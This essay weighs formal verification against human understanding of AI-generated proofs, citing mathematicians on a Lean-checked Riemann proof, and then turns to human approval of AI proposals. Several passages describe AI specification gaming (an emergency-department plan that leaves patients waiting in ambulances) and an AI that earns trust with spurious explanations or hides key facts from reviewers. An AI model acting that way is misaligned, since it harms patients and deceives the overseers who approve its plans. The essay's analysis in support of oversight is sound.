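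Understanding also helps people predict what will happen when conditions change. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One model produced readable rules, including that patients with asthma were at lower risk. This was correct for the hospitals in the data, because doctors there sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well. Checking the rule against more records from those hospitals would have confirmed it. But if a hospital had used it to decide whom to send home, patients with asthma would have lost the intensive care that lowered their risk. The most accurate model was a neural network, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because it might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see.

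Finally, someone who understands a solution is more likely to notice that it solves the wrong problem. Suppose a hospital asks an AI to reorganise its emergency department so that staff treat every patient within four hours of arrival. The AI returns a plan with thousands of parts and a valid proof that it meets the target. It meets the target by leaving patients in ambulances outside until a bed is free, because the software counts arrival from when a patient comes through the door. (English hospitals were accused of doing this in the 2000s, when they had a four-hour target.) A careful reader of the formal statement might catch the loophole in the definition of "arrival", but someone who knew how the plan worked would almost certainly notice it.

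### What mathematicians want from a proof

For about a year and a half before the Riemann proof appeared, an interviewer asked mathematicians how they would feel if an AI produced a proof of the hypothesis that Lean accepted but nobody could understand. Head Topics summarises their answers, which were about a hypothetical proof.

Leonardo de Moura said he would confirm the formal statement, run the proof through several different kernels and compare the results. If the results agreed, he would count the proof as a major achievement even if nobody understood it at first. Jordan Ellenberg of the University of Wisconsin–Madison said he would not count a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a proof if it ran to 20 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and no one could read it. These views are compatible, because de Moura was describing how people could become confident that the hypothesis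 is true, while Ellenberg was saying what he personally would count as a proof. Ellenberg's imaginary proof was also far longer than the one Alpöge released.

Daniel Litt thought the reaction should depend on why people couldn't understand the proof. If it was too complex to read in a lifetime, it would make mathematicians more confident of something they already strongly believed, but would hardly change their work. If the author had merely explained it badly, many mathematicians would try to decipher it, and AI could help them. Several of the AI proofs from 2026 seem to be merely badly explained. According to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University called OpenAI's papers on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis "horribly written". A few weeks later he said he had condensed the argument from 49 pages to half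 a page.

Long explanations don't always shrink like this, even when many people want them to. Terence Tao told the interviewer that the four-colour theorem still has no conceptually clear proof, half a century after mathematicians proved it by computer. Avigad quotes the mathematician William Thurston, who thought the controversy over that theorem had little to do with doubts about its truth, and that people wanted to understand why it was true. James Maynard of the University of Oxford said of the Riemann hypothesis that practically nobody had doubted it and "we really wanted to know why it was true".

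How much a check is worth by itself therefore depends on how much doubt there was. Scholze had real doubts about his theorem in condensed mathematics, so a formal check in Lean was what he needed. When experts already believe a conjecture, they learn less of what they want to know from such a check.

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, suggests why mathematicians rarely had to think about this before. In the past, someone who solved a hard problem usually also developed a technique, explained it to others and trained students in it. Solving problems was a good sign that all of this was happening, so mathematicians could reward solutions and get the rest as well. AI can produce the solutions without the rest. Tao describes five stages that a result should go through:

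1. Someone generates a proof.
2. Someone verifies it.
3. Someone explains it clearly.
4. Other mathematicians digest it, accept it and use it in their own work.
5. The result enters the textbooks, in its most natural form and with its connections to other results.

AI and proof assistants have greatly accelerated the first two stages. The Riemann proof passed both within weeks, but mathematicians are still working on the third. Tao expects AI to get better at explaining, but argues that authors and their tools can't speed up acceptance by the community in the same way. He therefore predicts a backlog at every stage after the first. He says authors should publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it, and he considers a proof incomplete if no human can properly explain it, even if a computer has verified it.

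Tao also wrote on a Lean forum that a machine's proof can pass every check and still lack the "penumbra" of insight that comes from doing the work by hand. People who spend months on a problem learn which approaches fail and why, and some of this shows in what they write. Readers can see where the difficulty lies from an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma. AI prose tends to make hard and easy steps look alike, but a polished human proof can do the same. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), Timothy Gowers has stressed that finished proofs commonly leave out how they were discovered. Still, readers can usually ask a human author how they found the proof.

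*Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) criticizes Tao's stages for beginning too late, since they describe only what happens once there is a claim to prove. Turing's 1936 paper went through all of the stages, but its most original step came earlier, when Turing noticed that a clerk following rules could be an object of mathematics. The criticism is fair as a limit on what the stages explain, but it does not weaken Tao's point that much work remains after a proof is verified.

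Brian Conrad of Stanford University said it was "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release the Riemann proof without fully understanding it, according to a newspaper report excerpted on the blog Off the Kuff. Conrad was not neutral, because he had supervised the doctoral thesis of Alessandro Masullo, whose rival draft came out the same day. But his complaint has force whoever makes it, because an author who doesn't understand a proof can't answer questions about it or be sure whose ideas it uses, and leaves other people to explain it.

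In Alpöge's defence, he was open about what he had not mastered and promised an explanation. Business Standard reports that he felt he couldn't write a readable account himself. Releasing the code before he understood everything also let others start shortening and explaining the proof immediately. Tao's rule is a good reason not to publish the result as a finished paper, but it is no reason to keep a checked proof secret.

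*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) proposes that the machine's certificate settles whether a statement is true, while the mathematical community's acceptance decides whether it is yet mathematics. This division accommodates most of these views. It also fits the Clay Mathematics Institute's rules for its million-dollar Riemann hypothesis prize, which require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians.

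### Approving an action that nobody fully grasps

People who oversee AI systems have to decide, often quickly, whether to let them act. Suppose an AI proposes 40,000 new rules for directing traffic through a bank's computer network, along with a proof that no visitor's device can reach the payment system and that every branch can. A manager could reasonably approve the rules even though nobody can say why the AI chose them over others. The two guarantees are short enough to read and cover the failures the bank most fears, and a kernel that the AI did not write has checked the proof. Technicians can test whether the equipment follows the rules, and can restore the old ones within minutes if something unexpected happens.

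Now suppose the AI proposes a change to the way its successor will be trained, and proves that the successor will do at least as well on 10,000 safety tests. This proof may be just as valid, but the people in charge also want to know how the successor will behave in situations the tests leave out. The doctors with the pneumonia model had the same problem, because its accuracy on past patients did not show what would happen once the hospital acted on its predictions. If the successor is dangerous, restoring the old model may not undo the harm. The proof would be useful evidence, but not enough to justify approving the change.

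### When trust takes the place of explanation

When people can't follow an explanation, they may approve the action anyway because they trust the AI. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) argues that this can happen even when both sides are honest, rational and eager to communicate. The paper treats explaining as a search, in which the explainer has to find a concept the listener also has and then build a chain from it to the new idea. If the explainer knows N concepts, shares K of them with the listener and tries them at random, finding a shared one takes N/(K + 1) attempts on average. For an explainer with 100,000 concepts, that is 100 attempts if 999 are shared and 1,000 if only 99 are.

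Neither side knows how many concepts they share, so it can be rational to stop too early. Suppose 100 concepts are left to try, and the listener thinks it equally likely that 20 are shared or that none are. The first attempt has a 10% chance of success. After ten failures, the listener has good reason to suspect that nothing is shared, and the next attempt has only about a 2% chance. If each attempt takes an hour, the listener may well give up. But if 20 concepts were in fact shared, more than a fifth of the remaining 90 would have worked.

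The model is too pessimistic in assuming that explainers choose concepts at random. A good teacher works out from a student's questions what the student already knows, and an AI can try many approaches quickly. The model is also too optimistic in assuming that the listener can follow any chain of ideas, however long, ignoring the limits of working memory. It shows that honest explanation can fail, but not how often, so "inevitable" is too strong a word for the result.

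The consequences Truong and colleagues draw seem right regardless of the model. Someone who accepts a conclusion on trust can't adapt it, apply it independently or teach it properly. They also warn that an AI can earn trust with fluent but spurious explanations, and that people then ask for fewer. A reviewer might check the first ten proposals carefully, skim the next ten and approve the rest after reading a summary. The approvals would all look the same in the records. An organisation could detect this by occasionally submitting a proposal with a serious flaw planted in its argument. Reviewers who approve it are relying on trust, even if they think they are checking the argument.

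Trust is sometimes justified. Everyone who uses Lean trusts its kernel, but the independent checking programs give them a reason to trust it that doesn't depend on how persuasive a proof sounds. A model that explains its own proposal doesn't provide that kind of reason.

### Are local checks enough?

In logic, true premises and valid steps establish a conclusion even if nobody has grasped the whole argument. Requiring someone to grasp the whole would rule out much of what people already know, including the classification of finite simple groups and the result of Hardwig's 99 physicists. It would arguably rule out any long proof by a single author too, since the author accepts page 40 while relying on memory for page 3. The feeling of having grasped the whole is also a poor safeguard, since experts accepted an earlier, mistaken proof by Scholze that a kernel would have rejected.

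One argument against relying on such an explanation is that checking a proof does not show that its conclusion is the one people needed or that its premises fit the world. In a human collaboration, someone understands each part, and any of those people may object that the project makes no sense. A proof checker's kernel will accept a valid proof that patients wait less than four hours even if the time they spend waiting in ambulances isn't counted. People can't count on luck to keep such gaps harmless if an AI is searching for any plan that satisfies the specification. Tao told Live Science that if people give AI systems a goal, "they will cheat like crazy to achieve the goal".

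The first argument is convincing for a theorem with a short statement. The second is stronger for most plans that affect people, because nobody can write down everything that matters about the outcome. That does not mean someone has to hold the whole plan in mind. A manager could have rejected the emergency-department plan after reading one sentence saying that patients wait in ambulances until a bed is free. The hard part is getting that sentence out of a plan with thousands of parts, when the AI that wrote it may have learned to leave that sentence out.
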